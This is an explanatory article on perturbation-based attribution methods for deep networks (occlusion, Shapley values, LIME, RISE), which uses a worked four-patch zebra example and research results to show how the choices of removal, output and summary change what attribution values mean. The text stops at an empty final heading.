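# Perturbation-based explanation of deep networks and the meaning of attribution values

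## How perturbation methods explain a network's output

Perturbation-based explanation techniques test which parts of an input a machine-learning model relies on. The investigator changes part of the input, runs the model again and compares the new output with the old one. For example, if covering a dog's head in a photograph halves the probability of "dog", the head mattered to that result. If the output stays the same when the lawn is covered, this suggests that the model did not rely on the lawn.

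Perturbation methods exist because inspecting a deep neural network's weights does not reveal why a given input produced a given output. A deep network is a function built from many layers of simple units, and training automatically sets its weights, which often number in the millions or billions. Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021), in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, trace the use of perturbations on such networks to a study by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who covered parts of photographs with a grey square and recorded the effect on the predicted class. Researchers have since perturbed video, text and software code in the same way.

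Most of these methods give each part of the input a number, called its attribution value, meant to express how important that part was to the output. Different methods can give very different values for the same network and input, and researchers disagree about what, if anything, the values mean.

### Outputs and local explanations

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every class it has learned, such as "guitar" or "Labrador". The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. An explanation deals with one logit or probability at a time, and that number is the output.

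In *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced the LIME method, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave Google's Inception network a photograph. The network's three most likely classes were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). They explained each probability separately, with its own set of image regions. The guitar was acoustic, and they traced the mistake to the fretboard.

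A local explanation accounts for a model's output on one input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can check this list against their medical knowledge. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The two can differ, because a symptom that matters for most patients may play no part in one patient's diagnosis.

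The same researchers tested whether local explanations help people notice a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs. Every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing the explanations, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing them, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers had planted a crude defect, which students could spot by seeing only roughly where the important regions were. The experiment supports using explanations for that purpose, but it gives no reason to think that a region with a score of 0.4 matters twice as much as one with 0.2.

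### Querying a network from outside

Perturbation needs very little access to the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several degrees of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, a person can only choose inputs and study the outputs. White-box access gives full access to the model's internals, including its weights, activations and gradients, and allows further training. Grey-box access falls in between, for instance when the owner reveals only some of the internal activations. A method that needs only black-box access is model-agnostic, meaning that the same procedure works on a neural network, a decision tree or a model whose design is not public.

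Many people who want an explanation are in this position. Companies often keep the weights on their own servers and sell answers through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send an input and receive an output. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 under API access, the most common form of release that year. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical investigator with black-box access is an external regulator or a response team that arrives after an incident.

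The query must return a usable number, which is difficult with language models. A chatbot may return only text, and Casper and colleagues count the probabilities behind the text as grey-box information. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, add that every perturbation requires another query, and that a small change to the prompt can lead to quite different generated text, which makes the size of the effect hard to measure. They query the closed model once, keep its answer, and use a smaller open model to compute how probable that answer remains as they remove parts of the prompt.

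They marked the five most influential words by hand in each of 50 questions. Their method matched these marks better than an earlier one that queried the closed model again for each perturbation, with a mean F1 score (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) of 0.51 against 0.37. But their perturbations test the smaller model rather than the closed one, and a match with human marks does not show that the closed model relied on the same words.

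Someone with access to a network's weights can also use gradient or propagation methods. Gradient methods compute how fast the output rises or falls as each input value changes slightly. Propagation methods pass the output backwards through the layers, by various rules, until every input value has received a share. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, point out that these methods score all the input values at once with one or a few forward and backward passes, whereas perturbation methods need only forward passes but usually many of them. Ribeiro and colleagues reported around ten minutes for a single explanation of Inception. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, describes gradients as the limit of infinitesimal perturbations. Removing a whole patch is a much larger change, though, and a nonlinear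 network may respond to it quite differently. Ivanovs and colleagues also warn that gradients tend to be noisy in large networks, and that some backpropagation methods produce the same picture whatever the network's weights are. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that proprietary APIs give no access to gradients, so gradient methods are rarely an option for models behind them.

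### Three choices

The perturbation methods a reader is most likely to meet are occlusion, LIME, RISE and SHAP. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that these and others, 26 by their count, share one structure. Each method simulates removing parts of the input, and three choices define it: how to remove the parts, which model behaviour to watch, and how to summarise the results.

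Before removing anything, the investigator has to divide the input into parts. An image can be divided into pixels, square patches or superpixels (connected areas of similar pixels), a text into words or sentences, and a table into columns. The choice of parts limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent superpixels can explain the label.

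Removal itself is less simple than it sounds, because most models accept only complete inputs. A network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels cannot take one with a hole in it. Most methods therefore put something in the place of the removed part, a reference value, such as black, the average colour or a blurred copy of the original. A mask records which parts stay, with a 1 for each part kept and a 0 for each part removed. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, write the perturbed image as

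x_S = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x₀

Here x is the original image, x₀ the reference image, S the set of parts kept, m the mask for S, and ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel. The original pixel is kept where the mask is 1 and replaced by the reference pixel where it is 0. Some methods average the output over many possible replacement values, or train a separate model for each set of features, instead of using a single fixed reference. The choice among these approaches can change the result considerably.

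A local explanation usually measures how a perturbation changes the probability or the logit of one class. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, treat these as two different settings. The distinction matters because equal changes in the logit can produce very different changes in the probability. Suppose there are only two classes and the logit of the other class stays at 0. Lowering the logit from 6 to 4 reduces the probability from 0.998 to 0.982, while lowering it from 1 to −1 reduces the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. Other methods measure the change in the model's loss, which is its error against the correct label, for one input or averaged over a dataset. The average gives a global explanation, for example of how much worse a medical model would predict without the patient's age.

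The first two choices define a function v(S), the output when only the parts in S are visible. Given those choices, this function contains everything that removal can reveal about the input, but a complete list of its values would take too long to compute and would be useless to a reader. With d parts there are 2^d possible sets. An image cut into 64 regions, as in Gu and colleagues' classification experiments, has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ sets, and a computer that evaluated a thousand per second would need more than 500 million years.

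Every method therefore has to condense v, and how it does so is the third choice. Covert and colleagues find two main forms of summary in the methods they survey: a numerical score for every part, or a selected set of influential parts. Any summary can be combined with any way of removing parts and any behaviour, and they built more than 60 new methods by recombining the choices made in existing ones. Occlusion and RISE both set the removed pixels to zero and explain the prediction, but they summarize the results differently. Occlusion records how far the output falls when one part is removed from the full input, while RISE averages the output over random masks that leave the part visible. People read both quantities as the importance of the part, although they are different.

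### A four-patch example

An invented case small enough to write out in full makes the third choice easier to examine. An image has four patches. Its output is the sum of two amounts: 0.8 if at least one of patches 1, 2 and 3 is visible, and 0.2 if patch 4 is visible. In symbols,

v(S) = 0.8 · [S contains 1, 2 or 3] + 0.2 · [S contains 4]

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. One might picture a photograph of a zebra, with stripes in each of the first three patches and the head in the fourth. Patches 1 to 3 are redundant: they are three views of the same evidence, and a second view adds nothing to the first. Patch 4 adds separate evidence. Four patches make 16 possible sets, but the output takes only four values.

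| Visible patches | Number of sets | Output v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Patch 4 only | 1 | 0.2 |
| One or more of patches 1–3, without patch 4 | 7 | 0.8 |
| One or more of patches 1–3, with patch 4 | 7 | 1.0 |

In a real network, a second striped patch would probably raise the probability of "zebra" a little further. Redundancy is still common, because an object in a photograph usually fills more than one patch.

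Any of the first three patches could be called the most important, because each alone brings the output to 0.8, four times what patch 4 achieves alone. But one could also argue for patch 4, because it has no substitute, while none of the other three is necessary as long as another of them remains visible. Someone might also decline to rank patches 1 to 3 individually, arguing that it only matters that one of them is kept. More queries would not settle the disagreement, because the table already gives the network's exact output for every possible set of patches.

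Such disagreement is also common in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, since each follows from its own assumptions, and they want researchers to keep the scores and report the assumptions with them. Other researchers propose a different form of explanation. Gu and colleagues hold that many uses call only for a small region that supports the output, and Wang and Wang offer an order in which to delete the parts. These views differ on what the answer to "how important is this part?" should consist of, a question that comes before the choice of method.

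## Occlusion and Shapley values as effects of removal

On one view, a part's importance is how much the output changes when the part is removed. Occlusion measures this change once for each part, by removing it from the complete input. Shapley values average the change over many combinations of the other parts, from none of them present to all of them.

### Occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier had located the object in a photograph or was relying on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest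 feature in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the output depended most on the wheel, so inspecting only that layer would have misidentified the most important part of the image.

If N is the set of all parts, the occlusion value of part i is

occlusion(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

A positive value means the part supported the output, and a negative value means the output rose without it. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the same idea to text. They erased single words from sentences about films and computed the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. "Masterpiece" and "dreadful" were among the words with the highest scores. Some words had negative scores, such as "bonehead" in a very favourable sentence that called a film the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer.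 The classifier did better without the word, so the negative scores helped the researchers find words that worsened its predictions.

Researchers usually call occlusion leave-one-out when they apply it to language models. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, keep the model's original response fixed and compute its log-probability with the full prompt and again without a given passage. The difference is the passage's score. Scoring every part of an input with d parts takes d + 1 evaluations, or 65 for an image cut into 64 regions. This requires little compute for an image classifier but a lot for a large language model with a thousand sentences in its prompt. Liu and colleagues reduce the compute by a factor of more than 300 in some settings by reusing computation that the shortened prompts share, scoring paragraphs before sentences, and using a smaller model from the same family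 in place of the large one.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of evaluations need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their proof assumes that the output changes smoothly as one gradually fades out parts of the prompt, so that the higher-order terms of its Taylor expansion shrink quickly. They tested the method on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with twelve passages in the prompt, and removing the passage that contained the answer caused the largest fall. They present this as a proof of concept and concede that, with only twelve passages, removing each one in turn may be faster. The method also needs derivatives, so it can't be used with only black-box access to the model.

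The results also depend on the size of the removed piece. A small square may leave enough of an object visible for the network to recognise it, while a large one may cover several things at once, so their effects cannot be separated. Suppose the four patches of the running example lie in a row. A window one patch wide never lowers the output by more than 0.2, but a window over patches 1 to 3 lowers it by 0.8. The step between positions determines how many times the network must run. A 32-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image has 625 positions, each of which requires one run.

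The size of the removed text made less difference in the documents that Liu and colleagues studied. The sum of the sentence scores in a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the score for removing the whole paragraph. This suggests that sentences within a paragraph seldom duplicated each other's evidence, which will not be true of all documents.

### When parts duplicate each other

With all four patches visible, the output of the example is 1.0. Removing patch 1 leaves patches 2 and 3, so the output stays at 1.0 and patch 1 scores 0. Patches 2 and 3 score 0 for the same reason. Removing patch 4 lowers the output to 0.8. The occlusion values are

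(0, 0, 0, 0.2)

A reader who took these numbers as shares of the evidence would conclude that only the zebra's head mattered, although the three striped patches together account for 0.8.

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one adjective leaves the sentiment as clear as before. They also prove that occlusion achieves the best possible result on a test that compares the ranking of parts with the effects of removing each part alone, because the test and the method measure the same quantity. Occlusion values are therefore always correct about single removals, but they contain no information about the effect of removing several parts together.

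How much this matters depends on how often evidence repeats. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied questions about long documents that state the same fact more than once. In one report, two charts and two sentences give the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and masked first the region that the benchmark lists as the evidence, then every copy they had found. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the answers survived the first masking but not the second. GPT-6.1 Sol kept 94% of its answers after the first and 53% after the second.

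Yuan and colleagues conclude that masking one region tests whether that region is necessary, while masking every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact. They add that neither test can identify which copy the model used. The samples are small (25 to 32 answers per model), and the answers that survived the second masking may reflect copies the annotators missed or facts the model could supply by itself. Still, all four models showed a large gap between the results of the two tests.

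Removing duplicates together solves the problem for someone who knows which parts are duplicates. Without that knowledge one would have to try every group.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value takes every group of input parts into account. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. When it is applied to a network, the members are the parts of the input, and v(S) is the network's output when only the parts in S are present.

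Start with an empty input and add the parts one at a time in a random order. Credit each part with the rise in output at the moment it arrives. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give this definition and an equivalent one that groups the orders by the set S of parts that arrive before part i:

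φ(i) = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of parts in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in S precede i, because there are |S|! ways to arrange those parts and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the parts after i. The occlusion value appears in this sum with weight 1/d, in the term where S contains every part except i.

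For patch 1 of the example, the sum comes down to three lines.

| Patches already visible | Proportion of orders | Rise when patch 1 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0.8 |
| Patch 4 only | 1/12 | 0.8 |
| Any set with patch 2 or 3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Patch 1 raises the output by 0.8 in a third of the orders, so its value is 0.267. The same holds for patches 2 and 3. Patch 4 adds 0.2 whenever it arrives. The Shapley values are

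(0.267, 0.267, 0.267, 0.2)

and they add up to 1.0. The striped patches now have credit for their 0.8.

The usual argument for this particular average is that it is the only rule with four properties, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the full and the empty input.
- Symmetry: two parts that add the same amount in every context have the same value.
- Dummy: a part that never changes the output has the value 0.
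- Additivity: if v is the sum of two functions, each part's value is the sum of its values for the two.

In this example, the axioms determine the values without any averaging. The output is the sum of a stripe function worth 0.8 and a head function worth 0.2. In the stripe function, patch 4 is a dummy and the other three patches are symmetric, so each of those three must receive a third of 0.8. In the head function, patches 1 to 3 are dummies, so patch 4 must receive the whole 0.2. Additivity then gives the values above.

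The general proof works the same way. Any v with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which equals 1 if all the parts in some set T are visible and 0 otherwise. For each such function, symmetry, dummy and efficiency require the value to be split equally among the parts in T. By additivity, the attributions for v are the weighted sum of these splits.

Any other rule must therefore break an axiom. Occlusion breaks efficiency, since its values in the example add up to 0.2 instead of 1.0. Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop symmetry and average only over orders that put causes known to the user before their effects. If patch 1 had to come first, the values in the example would be (0.8, 0, 0, 0.2).

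### Sampling the orders

An exact calculation needs the output for all 2^d sets of parts, so most users estimate the values instead. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, describe the simplest way, which they use to decide which sentences to keep in a language model's prompt. They draw a random order, add the sentences one at a time, record each rise, and average the results over M orders. With n sentences this takes about M × n evaluations. (The popular SHAP software often uses a weighted regression instead, which the next section explains.)

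Within any single order the rises add up to the total, so the estimates satisfy efficiency for any number of sampled orders, and only the division among the parts is uncertain. In the four-patch example, patch 4 receives exactly 0.2 in every order, and whichever striped patch comes first receives the entire 0.8. After 100 orders, the typical error for a striped patch is about 0.04.

Chen and colleagues also prove a general bound. If v always lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ every sampling error is at most

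B · √( 2 ln(2n/δ) / M )

With 64 image regions and an output between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires about 6,300 orders, or 400,000 evaluations. Halving the error takes four times as many. The bound covers the worst case and real errors are usually smaller, but it shows how little a small sample guarantees. Chen and colleagues use 50 orders for about ten sentences, where the bound allows an error of up to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

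They can evaluate so many sets because they query a small network instead of the language model. This network has three million parameters and was trained to rank useful sentences above distractors. Using it suits their purpose of shortening prompts, but it means that their values describe the small network rather than the language model. In their comparison, leave-one-out gave duplicated sentences scores near zero, and Shapley values largely avoided this problem.

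### Dividing a total and predicting a change

Kumar and colleagues object that a Shapley value does not correspond to any change a person could make. The effect of changing one part is only one of the many terms in the average, and the average need not resemble it. In the example, patch 1 has the value 0.267, but adding or removing it changes the output by either 0 or 0.8. Patch 1 also ranks above patch 4, although removing patch 1 from the full image leaves the output unchanged and removing patch 4 lowers it by 0.2.

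One of their examples is a model that multiplies its inputs. If the inputs are independent and average zero, every input receives an equal share of the output, even if one of them is 1 and another is 100. They trace this to the additivity axiom, which suits additive models but has no obvious justification for others. Another example has a single input, with the output 2 − (x − 1)². For a person with x = 1, the output is at its peak and any change in x lowers it, but the Shapley value is 2, which might suggest that a higher x would help.

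Averaging can also hide an effect completely. Suppose a part raises the output by 0.5 when it comes first and lowers it by 0.5 when it comes second. Its Shapley value is 0, the same as for a part the network ignores. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some functions and inputs, a relevant feature has a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero one, which ranks them in the wrong order.

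The division also depends on how one cuts up the input. If the same photograph were cut so that the zebra's stripes filled five patches instead of three, the same network could give each stripe patch 0.16, and the head, at 0.2, would move from last place to first. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about tables, where adding a duplicate of one column changes the attributions of all the columns.

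Defenders reply that people often want the credit divided. According to Kumar and colleagues, Merrick and Taly read Shapley values as jointly explaining why the output is f(x) rather than f(r), where r is a reference input. On this reading, the three striped patches together account for 0.8, and an equal split is fair because none contributed more than the others. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, add that users can choose r to suit the purpose of the explanation. For someone whose loan application failed, choosing a reference applicant of the same age gives age an attribution of zero, so the explanation covers only things the person could change. *Shapley in Context* (2026) defends such reference-based values for language models that read financial text, on the grounds that they preserve relations an analyst would expect, though it concedes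 that they take a lot of computation.

This reply gives the complete set of values a definite meaning, as a division of one stated difference under stated rules, but it does not make a single value a forecast. The rejected applicant still cannot tell from one value what a better qualification alone would do, and occlusion is the right calculation for that question. The distinction is easy to miss in practice. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still used them to judge whether a model was ready for release.

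### Several Shapley values for one model

The axioms determine one set of values only after someone has chosen v. Sundararajan and Najmi compare several ways to define v for the same model. Baseline Shapley replaces each absent feature with its value in one reference input. A variant averages the results over many reference inputs. The conditional definition averages the model's output over all cases in the data that share the values of the features in S.

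A linear model trained to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements of 442 patients used only three of the measurements. Baseline Shapley gave the other seven a value of zero, while conditional Shapley gave them nonzero values, because a measurement the model ignores can still carry information about one it uses. In the extreme case where each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the patient and so determines the model's output. All ten then receive the same value, regardless of how the model uses them.

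The zebra photograph shows the same effect. Suppose stripes and a zebra's head always occur together in the data, and zebras are so rare that the average output is close to 0. The expected output given any one patch is then the full 1.0. Each patch therefore has a conditional Shapley value of 0.25, so the values for the stripes and the head no longer differ.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. An auditor may want to know that a lender's model, which never receives an applicant's race, relies on a postcode that acts as a proxy for race. A conditional value can reveal this. But a non-zero value would mislead an auditor who wants to check that the model ignores a certain column. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley, and prove that it is the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms stated for the model itself. The proof holds for a given reference input, and they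 accept that sometimes no reference is compelling. According to Sarpong and Commey, the conditional values agree with those based on replacing features only if the features are independent, which patches of a photograph are not.

The freedom to choose v can be an advantage when a researcher has a precise question. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, studied models that answer questions about images and sometimes ignore the image, for instance by calling a banana yellow when the picture shows another colour. They first recorded the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers from the text alone, p_text. They then defined

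v(S) = KL(p_text ‖ p_∅) − KL(p_text ‖ p_S)

where p_S gives the answer probabilities when only the question words and image regions in S are visible, p_∅ those when none are, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A positive Shapley value means that a word or region pulls the answer towards what the model would have said without looking.

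They computed one bias score per question from the average values of the words and of the image regions. To speed up the calculation, they trained a separate network to predict the Shapley values, which was 187 times faster than estimating them by regression. On a benchmark designed to expose this bias, accuracy pooled across nine models was 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest scores and 15% in the tenth with the highest. These results are good evidence that the combined score tracks errors, but weaker evidence about any single word's value, because averaging removes the differences between words before the score is compared with accuracy.

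## LIME and RISE scores from many random perturbations

Removing one part at a time can miss evidence that the network finds in several places. Ribeiro and colleagues ran into this problem when a procedure that removed single features failed to recover many of the features a decision tree had used. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), removes many parts at once, in random combinations. A part counts as important if the output tends to be higher for the altered copies that keep it than for those that lack it. RISE applies the same idea with a simpler calculation.

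### Fitting a linear model to masked copies

LIME takes five steps:

1. Split the input into d parts, usually superpixels for an image and distinct words for a text.
2. Draw random masks, each of which keeps some parts and removes the rest.
3. Run the network on every masked copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs and report its coefficients as the attribution values.

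The linear model, called the surrogate, predicts the output from the parts that a copy keeps:

g(S) = w₀ + Σ over i in S of wᵢ

Here w₀ is the intercept and wᵢ the coefficient of part i. LIME chooses the surrogate that minimises

Σ over the sampled S of [ π(S) · (v(S) − g(S))² ] + Ω(g)

The first term adds up the squared errors, each multiplied by the copy's weight π(S). The second, Ω, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity if more than K coefficients differ from zero, so that a person has at most K parts to read. For the guitar photograph, K was 10. Because finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, they select K parts with Lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those parts by least squares.

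"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME against a known answer, using product-review classifiers trained to rely on at most ten words in any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of these words on average. The paper also used LIME to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. Both results support using LIME to find the parts of an input that a model uses.

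### Kernel width

The size of a coefficient depends heavily on the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues use an exponential kernel,

π(S) = exp( −D(S)² / σ² )

where D(S) is the distance between the masked copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width. With a large σ, all copies count almost equally. With a small one, only copies that lack very few parts have any influence.

Suppose first that all 16 masks of the four-patch example have equal weight. The coefficient of a patch is then the average output over the eight masks that keep it, minus the average over the eight that remove it. This is 0.9 − 0.7 for every patch, so the coefficients are

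(0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)

and the intercept is 0.4. The surrogate predicts 1.2 for the full image, where the network gives 1.0, and 0.4 for the empty one, where it gives 0. It errs because the first striped patch to appear raises the output by 0.8 and later ones add nothing, whereas a linear model has to credit a patch with the same rise every time.

When the weight concentrates on the full image and the four copies that each lack one patch, a model with an intercept and four coefficients can match these five outputs exactly. Its coefficients are then the occlusion values, (0, 0, 0, 0.2).

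A third set of weights produces the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME's weights are heuristic, and derived the ones that make the regression satisfy the Shapley axioms:

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. For four patches, the weight is 1/4 for a mask that keeps one or three of them and 1/8 for a mask that keeps two. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full image, so the surrogate must match the network exactly on both. In the example, this fixes the intercept at 0 and the sum of the coefficients at 1.0, and the best fit is (0.267, 0.267, 0.267, 0.2). Lundberg and Lee named this method KernelSHAP. Every query helps to estimate all the values together, so KernelSHAP needs fewer queries than sampling orders does to reach similar accuracy.

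The table also includes the default setting of LIME's image software. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes this setting. The software measures distance as 1 − √(|S|/d), replaces σ² with 2σ² in the kernel, and sets σ to 0.25. Copies missing zero, one, two, three and four patches then have weights of 1, 0.87, 0.50, 0.14 and 0.0003.

| Weights on the 16 masks | Patches 1–3, each | Patch 4 | Intercept |
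|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| LIME's default for images | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Full image and single deletions only | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.267 | 0.2 | 0 |

The network, the parts and the regression are the same in every row, but the stripes rank equal to, below or above the head depending on the row. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved more generally that LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all fit a linear model to the network and differ in which perturbed inputs count. They also proved that no explanation can be accurate everywhere unless the network is as simple as the surrogate. In the example, any linear model misses the true output by at least 0.27 for at least one of the 16 masks. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile before specifying the perturbed inputs on which it should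 be accurate.

LIME's name suggests an answer, namely inputs close to the original. For images, though, the software rarely produces any. It tosses a fair coin for each superpixel, and the photographs that Garreau and Mardaoui used had about 60. Fewer than one random copy in 10,000 would keep 45 or more of them. Narrowing the kernel cannot help much, because there are almost no close copies for it to favour. In practice, the coefficients describe how the network responds to photographs with about half their area blanked out. (The original paper first draws at random how many parts to keep, which yields more copies near the original.)

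### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dispense with the surrogate. The score of a pixel is the average output over the random masks that keep it:

RISE(i) = average of v(S) over random S that contain i

Masking each pixel independently would require far too many samples, and scattered changes to single pixels can affect a network's output unpredictably. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore keep or mask each cell of a 7 × 7 grid at random with equal probability, enlarge the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shift it by a random number of pixels. They used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. For one photograph of several sheep, the network's output also included evidence for a cow, and the map for "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep.

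In the four-patch example, suppose each patch is kept independently with probability 1/2. A copy that keeps patch 1 always gets 0.8 for the stripes and gets 0.2 for the head half the time, so the average output is 0.9. A copy that keeps patch 4 always gets 0.2 for the head and gets 0.8 for the stripes seven times out of eight, when at least one striped patch is kept, so the average is again 0.9. All four patches score 0.9. A fifth patch showing empty sky, with no effect on the output, would score 0.8, because that is the average output over all masks. A high score alone therefore does not show that a part matters, and one has to compare it with the overall average.

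Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis of LIME gives the exact relation between LIME and RISE scores, although they do not discuss RISE. With a very wide kernel, a LIME coefficient equals twice the difference between the average output with the part kept and the overall average. In the example this is 2 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.2, as in the first row of the table. RISE and wide-kernel LIME therefore rank the parts in the same order, but a score of zero is meaningful only for LIME.

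The tie at 0.9 also depends on keeping exactly half the patches. If each patch stays with probability 0.25, the striped patches score 0.85 and the head scores 0.66, because the head often appears without stripes. At a probability of 0.75, the head scores 0.99 and the striped patches score 0.95. This probability has roughly the same role in RISE as the kernel width has in LIME, since both determine how much of the image is usually missing when the method scores a part.

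Petsiuk and colleagues compared the methods by removing the highest-scored pixels first and averaging the network's output as pixels were removed, so a lower average is better. On one network, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122 and a sliding occlusion window 0.142. But RISE used 8,000 masks and LIME 1,000, and the two divided the image differently, so the comparison does not show which formula is better.

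Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, separated these factors. They recombined ways of dividing the image, drawing masks and computing scores into more than 300 procedures, and ran them on 1,000 photographs and three networks. For each procedure they removed the lowest-scored pixels first, then the highest-scored first, and took the difference between the two average outputs. A larger difference is better. With 4,000 or 8,000 random masks, the LIME, SHAP and RISE formulas all came out between 24.0 and 25.8 percentage points. Other choices mattered more:

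- Masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing, in place of random ones, lowered the results to between 17.8 and 18.8.
- Superpixels in place of a square grid raised the average for RISE from 15.8 to 18.0.
- Blending the scores smoothly across the borders between segments raised it further, to 18.8.

The formula did matter when there were few masks. With 50 random masks, RISE scored 16.0, while LIME and SHAP scored only 6.8. This is probably because 49 segments and an intercept give the regression 50 unknowns, so 50 outputs leave no extra data to average out errors. The near tie at large samples is not very surprising, because Pihlgren and Främling's version of LIME weights all masks equally, so its ranking approaches that of RISE. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of the kernel width.

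### What the coefficients respond to

Garreau and Mardaoui asked whether LIME gives sensible explanations for models simple enough to analyse by hand. If the model is linear in the pixels, the coefficient of a superpixel is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's weight times the difference between the original pixel and its replacement. This coefficient does not depend on the kernel width. A superpixel whose replacement matches the original gets a coefficient of zero, however large the model's weights there.

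Garreau and Mardaoui also analysed a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If it extends over p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1). The importance is divided evenly, as they say, but the total also shrinks. Two superpixels get 1/2 each, for a total of 1, while five get 1/16 each, for a total of 5/16. Cutting an object into more pieces can therefore make it look less important, even though the output depends on it just as much.

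The coefficients also fail to distinguish a patch that has two substitutes from one that is useless without two others. If the network in the four-patch example needed all three striped patches, instead of any one of them, to add the 0.8, the coefficients with equal weights would still be 0.2 for every patch. Only the intercept would change, from 0.4 to −0.2. The Shapley values do not distinguish the two cases either. Occlusion does, because removing one striped patch would now lower the output by 0.8 instead of leaving it unchanged.

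Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME on real networks with integrated gradients, a white-box method that averages the gradient along a path from the replacement image to the original. For a network with a single hidden layer, the two methods chose almost the same five superpixels. For three large image classifiers, the overlap (superpixels chosen by both methods divided by those chosen by either) fell to 0.35–0.43, well above the 0.05 expected by chance.

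### Variation between runs

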